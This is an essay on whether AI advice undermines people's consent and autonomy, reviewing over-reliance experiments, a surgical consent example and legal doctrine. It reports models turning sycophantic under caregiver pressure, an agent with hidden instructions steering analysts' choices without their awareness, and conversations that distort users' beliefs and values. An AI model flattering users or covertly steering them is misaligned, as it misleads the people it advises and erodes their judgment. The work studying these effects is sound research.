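Someone who can't judge an answer can still decline to accept it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people do so when the answer comes from an AI. The 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

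In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In other experiments, refusal rates without AI were lower, between 17% and 36%, but refusals nearly vanished in all of them once AI was available, even when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. Across all the conditions with no money at stake, AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

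Three of the experiments also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one, with no payment or charge for declining. A participant who wants to earn money should answer only if she is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that repeated these terms before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, so they lost about half a cent per question on average. People with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, and lost about six cents per question. They evidently thought the AI's answers were more than guesses.

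Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same questions, all failed on the hardest ones but were often right about the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. On Pugh's account of rational belief, many of the participants' mistakes would count as false but reasonable beliefs, like the woman's belief in the incorrect 12% figure.

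The experiments give better evidence that people stop saying "I don't know" once an answer is available, and that they become more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. If it is, the effect would often be harmless, since people would be replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer.

### Advice about people's own lives

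There is some evidence that people also follow machine advice on matters they might take more care over than puzzles and film trivia. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about things such as health, careers and relationships. It also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People can evidently reject an argument they recognise as poor, which fits the finding that they resist falsehood best when they know something about the subject.

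We can't tell from either study how often people were right to follow the advice, because career advice rarely turns out simply right or wrong. Investment advice is easier to judge because a fund's return can be measured, but the return takes time to appear and depends partly on luck. Musso and Kappes (2023) had people play paid investment games with advice from an AI or a human, over 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in another. The man who moved his savings into a recommended fund made only one such choice, and its result may take twenty years to appear.

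Such choices are becoming common. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to find information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that 73% of the young investors it surveyed know that AI can give inaccurate information, but 38% think it fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. 44% wrongly believe that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and about a third wrongly expect compensation if the advice fails.

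The 38% might be following a defensible policy if the AI is good enough. The other answers are more worrying, because someone who thinks that a regulator has checked the advice, or that a public scheme will refund her losses, underestimates her risk. The regulator's figures measure beliefs, so they don't show how many people invested this way.

Professionals follow wrong advice too. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study would have done better to ignore the biased models' predictions. Patients may rely on a doctor to catch a program's errors, but the doctor can also miss them.

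### Knowing how little one understands

Following advice can be a good policy, but the person may not realise how little she understands of what she is agreeing to. This matters especially for Keren and Lev's view that consent can be valid despite poor understanding if the person knows her understanding is poor and withholds judgement accordingly. Villiger, and Kious and colleagues, also accept consent from people who recognise the limits of their understanding.

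Such a view is attractive because someone who knows that she doesn't understand can ask more questions, get a second opinion, or accept that she is taking a gamble. The participant in Bromwich and Millum's drug trial whom the researcher warned about unknown risks was in this position. A person who falsely believes that she understands has no reason to do any of these things.

Machine advice could remove this awareness while leaving her understanding as poor as before. This seems to have happened in the experiments with film questions, where people who would have said "I don't know" gave an answer instead and felt sure of it. In the puzzle experiment, too, people with the chatbot felt more confident even though it misled them about half the time. If the woman would have told her surgeon "I can't tell which option is better" before she heard the recommendation, and now believes that removal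 is better, the advice has taken away the awareness that Keren and Lev rely on to make her consent valid.

A general warning wouldn't necessarily restore it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments read that their adviser might be wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the FCA's young investors knew that AI makes mistakes. A person can accept that programs are sometimes wrong and still believe that this one is right about her.

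In their experiments, however, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answer, which is slightly different from what Keren and Lev's condition requires. A participant could be 76% sure that a uniform was red because an AI had told her so, while knowing that she couldn't remember it herself. She would be confident in the answer without any illusion about her own knowledge. We are often in this state when we trust a pharmacist, knowing that the dose is probably right and that we couldn't have worked it out ourselves.

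A person can also act while withholding judgement. Suppose the woman thinks, "I can't judge whether removal is better, so I'll go along with the program." She has delegated the decision while remaining aware of her ignorance. If she instead thinks, "Removal is better for someone like me," because the program recommended it, she has formed a belief that she may have no good grounds for. On Keren and Lev's view, her consent is clearly valid only if she knows that she can't judge, although she agrees to the operation and has it in both cases.

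Other theories treat this difference as less important. Faden and Beauchamp would doubt that either woman had autonomously authorised the operation itself without substantially understanding it, though the woman who knowingly left the decision to the program might have authorised her doctor to follow its advice. Bromwich and Millum could accept both women's consent if the surgeon had told them everything he should. But they also say that anyone seeking consent must correct misunderstandings they know to be common. If surgeons learned that a recommendation regularly makes patients overestimate their understanding, their duty of disclosure would include addressing that.

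An experiment could test whether this happens in consent. Researchers could give patients the same explanation of two treatments and also give half of them a program's recommendation. They would then ask everyone how well they understood the options and test what they knew. If the recommendation made people rate their understanding higher without improving their scores, the advice would be making them less aware of what they didn't know. If it raised only their confidence in the choice, Keren and Lev's condition would be safer than the film experiments suggest.

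### What reduces over-reliance

Any remedy should bring the advice people follow closer to the advice they ought to follow, so making them suspicious isn't enough. The experiments used different tasks, so their acceptance rates can't be compared directly, but each shows how a particular change affected its own participants. The table gives the results of two experiments that measured responses to both right and wrong advice.

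| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Puzzles, with pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |
| Everyday planning, assistant asks nothing | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Everyday planning, assistant asks two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 |

The puzzle figures come from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others and followed right advice slightly more often. By the two-option calculation, the break-even point rises from about 62% to about 84%, so their own judgment would add something even with quite a good adviser. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because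 the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't show how much each contributed. The group with pay and feedback also did better on a puzzle they had to solve without AI, 64.2% against 42.4%, so part of the benefit probably came from thinking harder in general.

Pay without feedback appears to do less. In the film experiments, small payments raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by five to seven points and reduced how often people asked for advice when it was optional. Even with payments, people who had AI declined no more than 8% of the questions. Larger stakes might have made them more cautious. A patient has far more at stake than ten cents, and her hospital can't sensibly add an incentive. It remains unclear whether fear of a bad outcome makes people check advice or rely on it more.

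Feedback without pay had a large effect in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where a model with a bad record persuaded 21% of the students who had received feedback and 48% of those who hadn't. It is also the hardest remedy to provide to a patient. The woman will have one operation and will never find out whether her tumour would have spread without it. Her hospital could use the outcomes of patients it watched to find out how often the program's estimates were right for women her age. Her surgeon could then share that record with her, since she can't build one up herself. It would help her decide how far to trust the program but, as the students' experience shows, it wouldn't help her notice a mistake in her own estimate.

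Clarifying questions that a program asks before giving advice have a less welcome effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday decisions such as finding a flat or buying a smart lock. Each scenario listed firm requirements, and two of the three plans each person saw broke one of them. For example, one plan proposed a two-week installation when the person needed the lock within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's plan always respected their answers.

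Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the plan (55 seconds compared with 81), and more often accepted it unchanged. As the table shows, they accepted more good plans and more faulty ones, so they were hardly better at telling good plans from faulty ones. They accepted 60% of plans whose fault lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of plans whose fault lay elsewhere. Being asked what they wanted apparently made people feel that the assistant had taken care of it. Zheng and colleagues avoid calling these figures over-reliance and under-reliance, because some people who rejected a good plan just preferred something else.

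This result complicates Allen and colleagues' proposal that a program should talk with patients about their values before they consent. The conversation may well help a patient work out what matters to her, but it may also make her less likely to notice that the program has recorded the wrong tumour size, especially if the program has just asked her about it sympathetically.

Forced reflection makes people do some of the thinking themselves. An interface might ask for their answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier research found that encouraging people to deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although people like it less. Shaw and Nave's second experiment fits with this. With no time limit, participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice (80.3% against 74.6%). With 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed wrong advice more often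 (72.3% against 67.4%), although the change was small enough to be due to chance. A doctor who gives the woman a recommendation and a consent form in the same five minutes does not help her judge the recommendation.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI mistakes. General reminders that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Source citations did better, probably because they make an answer easier to check. Explanations sometimes made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Describing where a particular system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. This suggests that hospitals should replace "this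 software may make mistakes" with something like "this software often overstates the danger for women over 60".

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most of these studies measure only whether people relied on a wrong answer. Few record whether people became suspicious or tried to check it. A patient who doubted the program, looked for confirmation and found none needs different help from one who never doubted it, but a study that records only reliance would count both the same way.

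Reflection is the easiest of these remedies to try in the woman's case. Before mentioning the program's recommendation, her surgeon could describe watching and removal, give the figures for each, and ask which way she is leaning and how sure she is. If she changes her mind after hearing the recommendation, he can ask why. She might name a fact she had overlooked. If she says only that the program must know better, he would know that she was delegating the decision and could ask whether she meant to.

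## Whose values decide when a question has no correct answer?

Unlike the puzzles and film questions, the woman's decision has no correct answer, even if every figure she heard was exact. Removal lowers her chance of a spread by eight percentage points but gives her a 15% chance of lasting harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be for her.

### The weighting inside the recommendation

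Let S be how bad a spread would be for the woman and H how bad the lasting harm would be, on the same scale. If her doctors watch the tumour, her expected loss is 0.12S. If they remove it, her expected loss is 0.04S + 0.15H. Removal is better for her only if

0.12S > 0.04S + 0.15H,

which simplifies to S/H > 15/8. She would have to find a spread more than 1.875 times as bad as the lasting harm. A woman who finds it three times as bad should have the operation, and one who finds it one and a half times as bad should not, though the two might agree about every medical fact.

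The program recommended removal, so it must in effect apply a ratio above 1.875, even if nobody chose one. If its developers trained it only to make spread as rare as possible, it gives lasting harm no weight and would recommend removal even if surgery harmed half of all patients. If they trained it on surgeons' past decisions, it reproduces roughly the average of those surgeons' judgments. The woman learns that the program recommends removal, but not how it weighs spread against lasting harm.

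Few people could state such a ratio, but a doctor can find out roughly where a patient stands. He might ask whether she would accept a 19% chance of the lasting harm to eliminate a 10% chance of spread. If she would, her ratio is above 1.9 and removal suits her.

The calculation leaves out the burden of living with an untreated tumour. If ten years of scans and worry were about 3% as bad for her as the lasting harm (0.03H), removal would be better at any ratio above 1.5. Errors in the estimates also change the threshold. If her real chance of a spread were 6%, she would need a ratio of at least 0.15/0.06, or 2.5, to prefer removal. The error would therefore mislead a woman whose ratio is 2, but removal would still be the better choice for a woman whose ratio is 5.

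A recommendation may suit someone but depend on reasons she rejects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent deciding whether to take a promotion or keep more time with the children. One adviser might recommend keeping the family time because being present is how you care for children, and another because refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.

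Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers discussing eight dilemmas like this one. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices), ahead of one that matched only their decision and one that matched both. Perhaps they wanted their concerns taken seriously but their conclusion challenged. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for letting one act for them. These were choices about imagined tasks, so they show what people say they want from an adviser but not whose advice they would follow.

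### Analysts whose adviser took sides by coin toss

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far skilled people let a program settle questions that have no correct answer. Fifty analysts who specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, received data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the farms, then recommend rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

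The task required four judgment calls before the recommendation, each with two defensible options. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. For example, measuring yield per hectare makes sense if land is scarce, and measuring yield per unit of operating cost makes sense if money is. Weighting results by production gives large farms more influence than counting each farm once.

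For each decision, a coin toss determined which option a participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin toss or the instructions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list of options. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rate of agreement for each decision.

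| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels, or change over time against other farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no influence. This means the share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other option.

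Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when analysts had stated a view before the agent argued for its own, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent took the opposite side and in 6% if it agreed with them. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. In 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

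Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that somebody had assigned the agent's opinions.

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The analysts recommended a roll-out 54% of the time when the agent favoured it and 36% of the time when it favoured discontinuing. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.069), but it was in a simpler one (p = 0.037). TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, points out that both figures come from one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. By that stage the analysts had a numerical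 result to compare with a target productivity gain of 3–4%, so the agent's opinion could influence them less.

But the earlier choices had helped produce the numerical result. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could resist the agent at the last step and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

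Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately gave the agent strong leanings to measure their effect, so everyday influence is probably weaker. The trial used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These weaknesses don't plausibly account for the 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups, but they limit how far the figure applies to other cases, such as surgeons advising on a familiar cancer.

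Ordinary use may be worse in one respect, because an agent with consistent leanings pushes everyone the same way, whereas the coin tosses pushed different analysts in different directions. When the agent had no assigned side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If a thousand hospitals used the woman's program, each patient might think she had made a personal decision, even though the same unstated ratio had tilted all of them towards removal.

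### Persuaded, or only going along?

On a more charitable reading of the trial, analysts who repeated the agent's argument may simply have found it good. The agent was honest and well informed, both options were sound, and the analysts were working in an unfamiliar field. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. Even among colleagues, few of us credit the person who first made a point we now accept.

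The agent may also have improved the work. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. The people who worked alone had less experience, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. Still, an adviser that gets the statistics right might also settle the judgment calls, so the analyst's report would be better but reflect less of her own judgment.

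The problem with the kinder reading is that there were good reasons on both sides, and the analysts mostly heard those for one. KIberblick quotes Herdagdelen and colleagues' explanation that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Similarly, a juror who heard only the prosecution might be convinced by good arguments, but the verdict would still depend on who had been allowed to speak.

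We can't tell from the analysts' own accounts whether they were persuaded or deferred. As Turner observes, asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The asking price swayed the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had gone by the property and their professional judgment.

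An experiment could vary the quality of the argument while keeping the adviser's recommendation the same. People who respond to reasons should follow a strong argument more often than a weak one, while people who defer should follow both about equally. Researchers could then show each analyst the best case for the option she rejected. An analyst who had been persuaded by the first argument would sometimes change her mind and sometimes explain why she hadn't. One who had deferred would have little to say, or would accept whichever argument she heard last.

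Analysts probably did some of both. Those who took a side and then switched had compared two positions, if only briefly. There is less evidence that analysts weighed the options in the 39% of decisions where they neither took a side nor asked for alternatives.

### Two tests of whether a choice is one's own

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a test that applies wherever a preference came from. People have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him, so when he takes the drug, he acts against the will he wants to have. The other is just as addicted but is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, the second addict has made his desire his own by endorsing it.

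The test needs some adjusting for the analysts, who were choosing statistical methods. An analyst endorses her choice if, on reflection, she is content to let the considerations behind it settle the matter. Most would probably pass. They gave their reasons without embarrassment, and those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. Even an analyst who credited the agent with the recommendation could pass, because she might be content to be guided by good advice.

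The endorsement test is weak here because an adviser skilful enough to change someone's preference will usually change what she endorses too. Frankfurt accepted this implication. He argued in a later essay that if a person identifies with what moves him, it doesn't matter how he came to do so. But if a coin toss decided whether an analyst came to endorse yield per hectare or yield per operating cost, it seems odd to say that either preference would be equally her own.

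John Christman, in his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*, instead asks how a desire developed. The desire is a person's own if she paid attention to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect. This last condition matters because a thoroughly indoctrinated person might approve of her own indoctrination. Blumenthal-Barby similarly asks what a person would think of an influence if she understood it, but Christman considers the whole history of a preference.

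The result of applying his test to the analysts may depend on how the process is described to them. Hardly anyone would object if a researcher said they had heard a sound argument and agreed with it. Many might object if he said that a coin had decided which argument they would hear and that the agent never told them the case for the other option. A defender of the choices could answer that chance shapes many of our convictions, for example through which teacher we happened to have. The analysts' complaint seems better founded, because someone had arranged for the agent to favour one side and hidden this from them, and they had asked it for help with a judgment they were supposed to be making.

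Christman's test therefore gives different results for different analysts. An analyst who learns everything that happened, looks at the rejected option and still prefers her own would pass, however the coin landed. One who feels that the agent took the decision from her would fail. Researchers could count each group by telling the analysts about the coin toss and letting them revise their choices. If most kept their original choices, the 86% figure would be much weaker evidence of a loss of autonomy.

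The woman's case is clearer. As far as we know, she has never considered how bad a spread would be compared with lasting harm, so all she can endorse so far is following the advice her doctor passed on. If she learned that the program gave lasting harm no weight, she would very probably reject the way it had led her to prefer removal. If she learned that it used a ratio of 3 and agreed with it, the choice would be hers on Christman's test, but she would have reached it through a fact that nobody had mentioned. Bromwich and Millum's disclosure test would also apply to a company that knew about the weighting and hid it.

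### Choices that advice cannot settle

Both tests assume that a person can form her own preference. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers choices where she may have no preference to discover. He uses the standard theory in which a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value. This requires beliefs about her options, their possible outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, and how much value each would have. He also assumes an ideal, unbiased program that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

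In an easy choice, the person can in principle rank her options, and the program mainly saves her time and prevents mistakes. The woman's decision would be easy if she already knew that she dreaded a spread three times as much as lasting harm. The program could supply accurate probabilities, and her own ratio would then determine which option was better for her.

Even here, Villiger notes a complication raised by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. A program that predicts preferences can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by changing people's preferences to match them. People tend to like what they see often, so a film service that keeps recommending thrillers may create the taste it predicted. A medical program that asked a patient about spreading tumours every week might similarly raise her fear until its recommendation suited her.

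Other choices are hard because the best options are "on a par", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. If two jobs were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary at one should tip the balance, but someone torn between very different careers often finds that a little more money doesn't settle the choice. A woman who can't decide between removal and watching could ask herself whether she would still be torn if the chance of lasting harm fell from 15% to 14%. If so, her options may be on a par.

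Villiger argues that a program can't discover the better of two options on a par, because neither is better. The person can still commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. A program can help by prompting her to reflect, somewhat as a friend might. On this view, a program that simply outputs "removal" wrongly treats the question as if it had a correct answer.

The last group consists of choices like those Ji examined, which may change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* made the problem well known with examples such as having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Villiger argues that AI can't supply that knowledge because no data exist that would predict the value of such an outcome for her, so it can't make the choice rational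 by the standard theory. He concludes that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice, AI assistance doesn't either.

Data from other patients could inform the woman's decision, but they cannot show which of her values should count. Researchers could ask thousands of patients with the same lasting harm how well they live, and a program could use the answers to predict what she would say in five years. Villiger allows that a program can help people estimate value when relevant data exist. But the prediction may describe a woman who has adapted to her injury and given up playing the violin without much regret, while the woman in the surgeon's office still cares about the violin. A program that counts only her later contentment favors her future values over her present ones.

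Much of the woman's difficulty could disappear once she knows the figures and has thought about the harm, and his conclusion is only that advice could not resolve what remains. An outsider would also find it hard to tell which kind of choice someone faces, because a person who hasn't thought much about her priorities and one whose options are on a par may both say "I can't decide".

### Programs that agree with the user

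An adviser can also fail in the opposite way, by repeating people's first inclinations back to them as advice. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) defines sycophancy in AI systems as tailoring answers to what the system predicts the user wants to hear, rather than to what is accurate or warranted. Sycophancy can be obvious, as when a system agrees too much, or less obvious, as when it mirrors the user by adopting their way of seeing the matter.

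Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how users' stated preferences affect the medical advice a language model gives. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, in which a caregiver asks about care for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. The patient's facts stayed the same, but the caregiver either asked neutrally or said they wanted a clinically worse option. A second language model played the caregiver for up to five turns, and a third judged the advice.

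Among cases that a model had first answered appropriately, a caregiver's stated preference for the worse option made inappropriate advice more common by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases by its first reply, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth, compared with about 19% by the fifth when the follow-up questions were neutral. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while repeating its clinical objections.

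Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and also found more inappropriate advice when the caregiver wanted the worse option. These rates may overstate what happens at home, because real caregivers might press a chatbot less persistently than a language model instructed to do so.

Mishra and colleagues studied questions where clinical evidence ranked the options. On the woman's question, however, an adviser should take her preference into account, because it is part of what makes an option right for her. If she says she dreads losing the use of her hand, a good adviser would give more weight to watching the tumour. A flattering adviser would also tell her that the tumour was less dangerous than the figures suggest. She would then get the recommendation she wanted, but might not realise that she had also been misled about the risk.

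A program can also agree with a patient too early. Her first remark may express a passing fright or repeat something her brother said that morning. If the program builds its case on that remark, it gives her reasons for a view she hasn't yet examined. Like the analysts' agent, which supplied its own weighting, a flattering program that argues for hers presents only one side.

The person talking to the program may not be the patient. In 112 elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues compared what happened when the patient asked for the worse option with what happened when the patient's adult child did. They found no clear overall difference in how far the advice deteriorated, and the models often went ahead without asking the caregiver what the patient wanted. If the woman's son told a chatbot on her behalf that the family wanted the tumour out, the advice might reflect his fear of losing her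 and take no account of her hands.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

Laboratory tests can't show how common such episodes are. In January 2026 a team including Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. An automated system designed to protect users' privacy rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions.

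A user might ask a chatbot whether her partner is manipulating her. The chatbot might confirm her suspicion without question, which could distort her understanding of the facts. It might tell her that protecting herself matters more than talking things through, which could replace her values with its own. Or it might write a confrontational message that she sends unchanged.

Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort people's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

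At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a service that handled a hundred million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 such conversations. Most of the others would be about code or recipes, where nobody's values are at stake, so the average over all conversations understates the risk for someone who goes to a chatbot with a painful personal decision.

An automated system rated each conversation's potential to displace the user's judgment, based on the text, and the researchers could rarely see what users did next. The ratings cover one company's product, so they can't show how other chatbots compare. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than others. Approval fell below the usual level when the text suggested that someone had acted on distorted advice or judgments, but it stayed high among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trains its models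 on users' approval could therefore reward conversations that displace users' judgment.

### Undue influence and independent advice

English law has long dealt with people who agree to things because they trust an adviser too much. Under its doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing influence over another person. A claimant can prove the abuse directly, or she can show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that the transaction calls for an explanation, such as a gift of her savings rather than a birthday present. If she takes the second route, the other side must show that she acted of her own free will. In some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, she does not have to prove the trust.

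In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave it nearly all her property. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered what remained of the property, because she had given it without independent advice while under the superior's influence. She did not have to show that the superior was dishonest or that the sisterhood was a bad cause. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

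The same idea applies to medical decisions. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that the refusal did not bind her doctors. Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may try hard to persuade a patient, as long as she still decides for herself and isn't merely saying what someone else wants. He thought that a patient who is tired and in pain is especially open to being overborne when the advice comes from a parent or spouse.

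Independent advice is the usual protection. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords considered wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. It said a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language what she was risking, and make clear that she had a choice. Lord Nicholls warned that advice has limits, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence. The analysts are an example, since they understood their methods well but mostly took whichever one the agent preferred.

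The doctrine would give the woman little help in court. Patients accept operations on medical advice every day, so her agreement hardly calls for an explanation, and nothing suggests that anyone overbore her will. The man who moved his savings might have a better case if he had trusted a website's automated adviser for months and it had steered him into the operator's own expensive fund. A court would have to decide whether trust in a program counts as trust in the company behind it. It seems sensible to say that it does, since the company designs the advice and keeps the fees.

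Judges developed the remedy of independent advice for human advisers, and applying it to programs would need care. Someone who checks one chatbot's advice with another may get no independent view, because both may use the same model, and Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent made the same choices in 91% of runs without being told to favour them. A program from a different company would be better, though both might have learned from much the same text.

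The woman also needs something different from an independent adviser than the wives did. Someone should check the 12%, but a second expert who confirmed it and also recommended removal might only add another hidden ratio. She would get more help from a nurse or doctor who had not seen the program's recommendation and had no stake in the operation. That person could ask what she does with her hands all day and how she would feel before each yearly scan, and then whether she would accept the 19% chance of harm to avoid the 10% chance of spread.

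## Does the power to refuse, override or withdraw amount to control?

Suppose the nurse asks her questions and the woman realises that she would rather have the tumour watched. She can still refuse the operation, and no surgeon may then perform it. When critics say that a program is making people's decisions for them, hospitals and technology companies often reply that the patient can refuse and the doctor can override the recommendation. Whether these powers give either of them control depends on whether they can use them in practice, and on what happens when they do.

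### When a person can use the power

The woman has to know that she can refuse, which may not be obvious if the hospital has already booked the operation. She also needs time. A patient who reads the consent form on the morning of surgery has the same legal right to refuse as a week earlier, but refusing is harder once she has arranged leave from work and her sister has driven up to look after her. Refusing must also change what happens. If she declines removal but her insurer will pay for nothing else, or the program books her again every three months, her refusal only delays the operation.

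She also has to be able to tell when to use the power. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that people often can't, because wrong advice usually looks like right advice. She can still judge whether she would rather live with a 15% risk of lasting harm or with a tumour that is being monitored, but not whether the program's 12% estimate is correct. The power to reject that estimate therefore gives her little protection unless somebody qualified checks it for her.

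Finally, she needs an alternative she could accept, though this condition is harder to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists say his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But by the same reasoning, a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die could not consent to it either, which is absurd. Miller and Wertheimer answer that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's threat does. On this view, the woman's cancer doesn't make her consent involuntary, although it leaves her with two bad options. A hospital might be taking an option away, though, if it closed its ordinary clinic when it bought the program and told her to accept the program's plan or go elsewhere.

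An option to refuse can also work as designed without giving the user the privacy she wanted. Data & Society points out that someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app may still need it for a ride-hailing app, and that companies can combine data from several apps to fill in what one of them lacks.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of control over machines comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for such control. The person may lack information or options, as when the job consists of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Or the person may have real influence but not understand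 what the system can and can't do.

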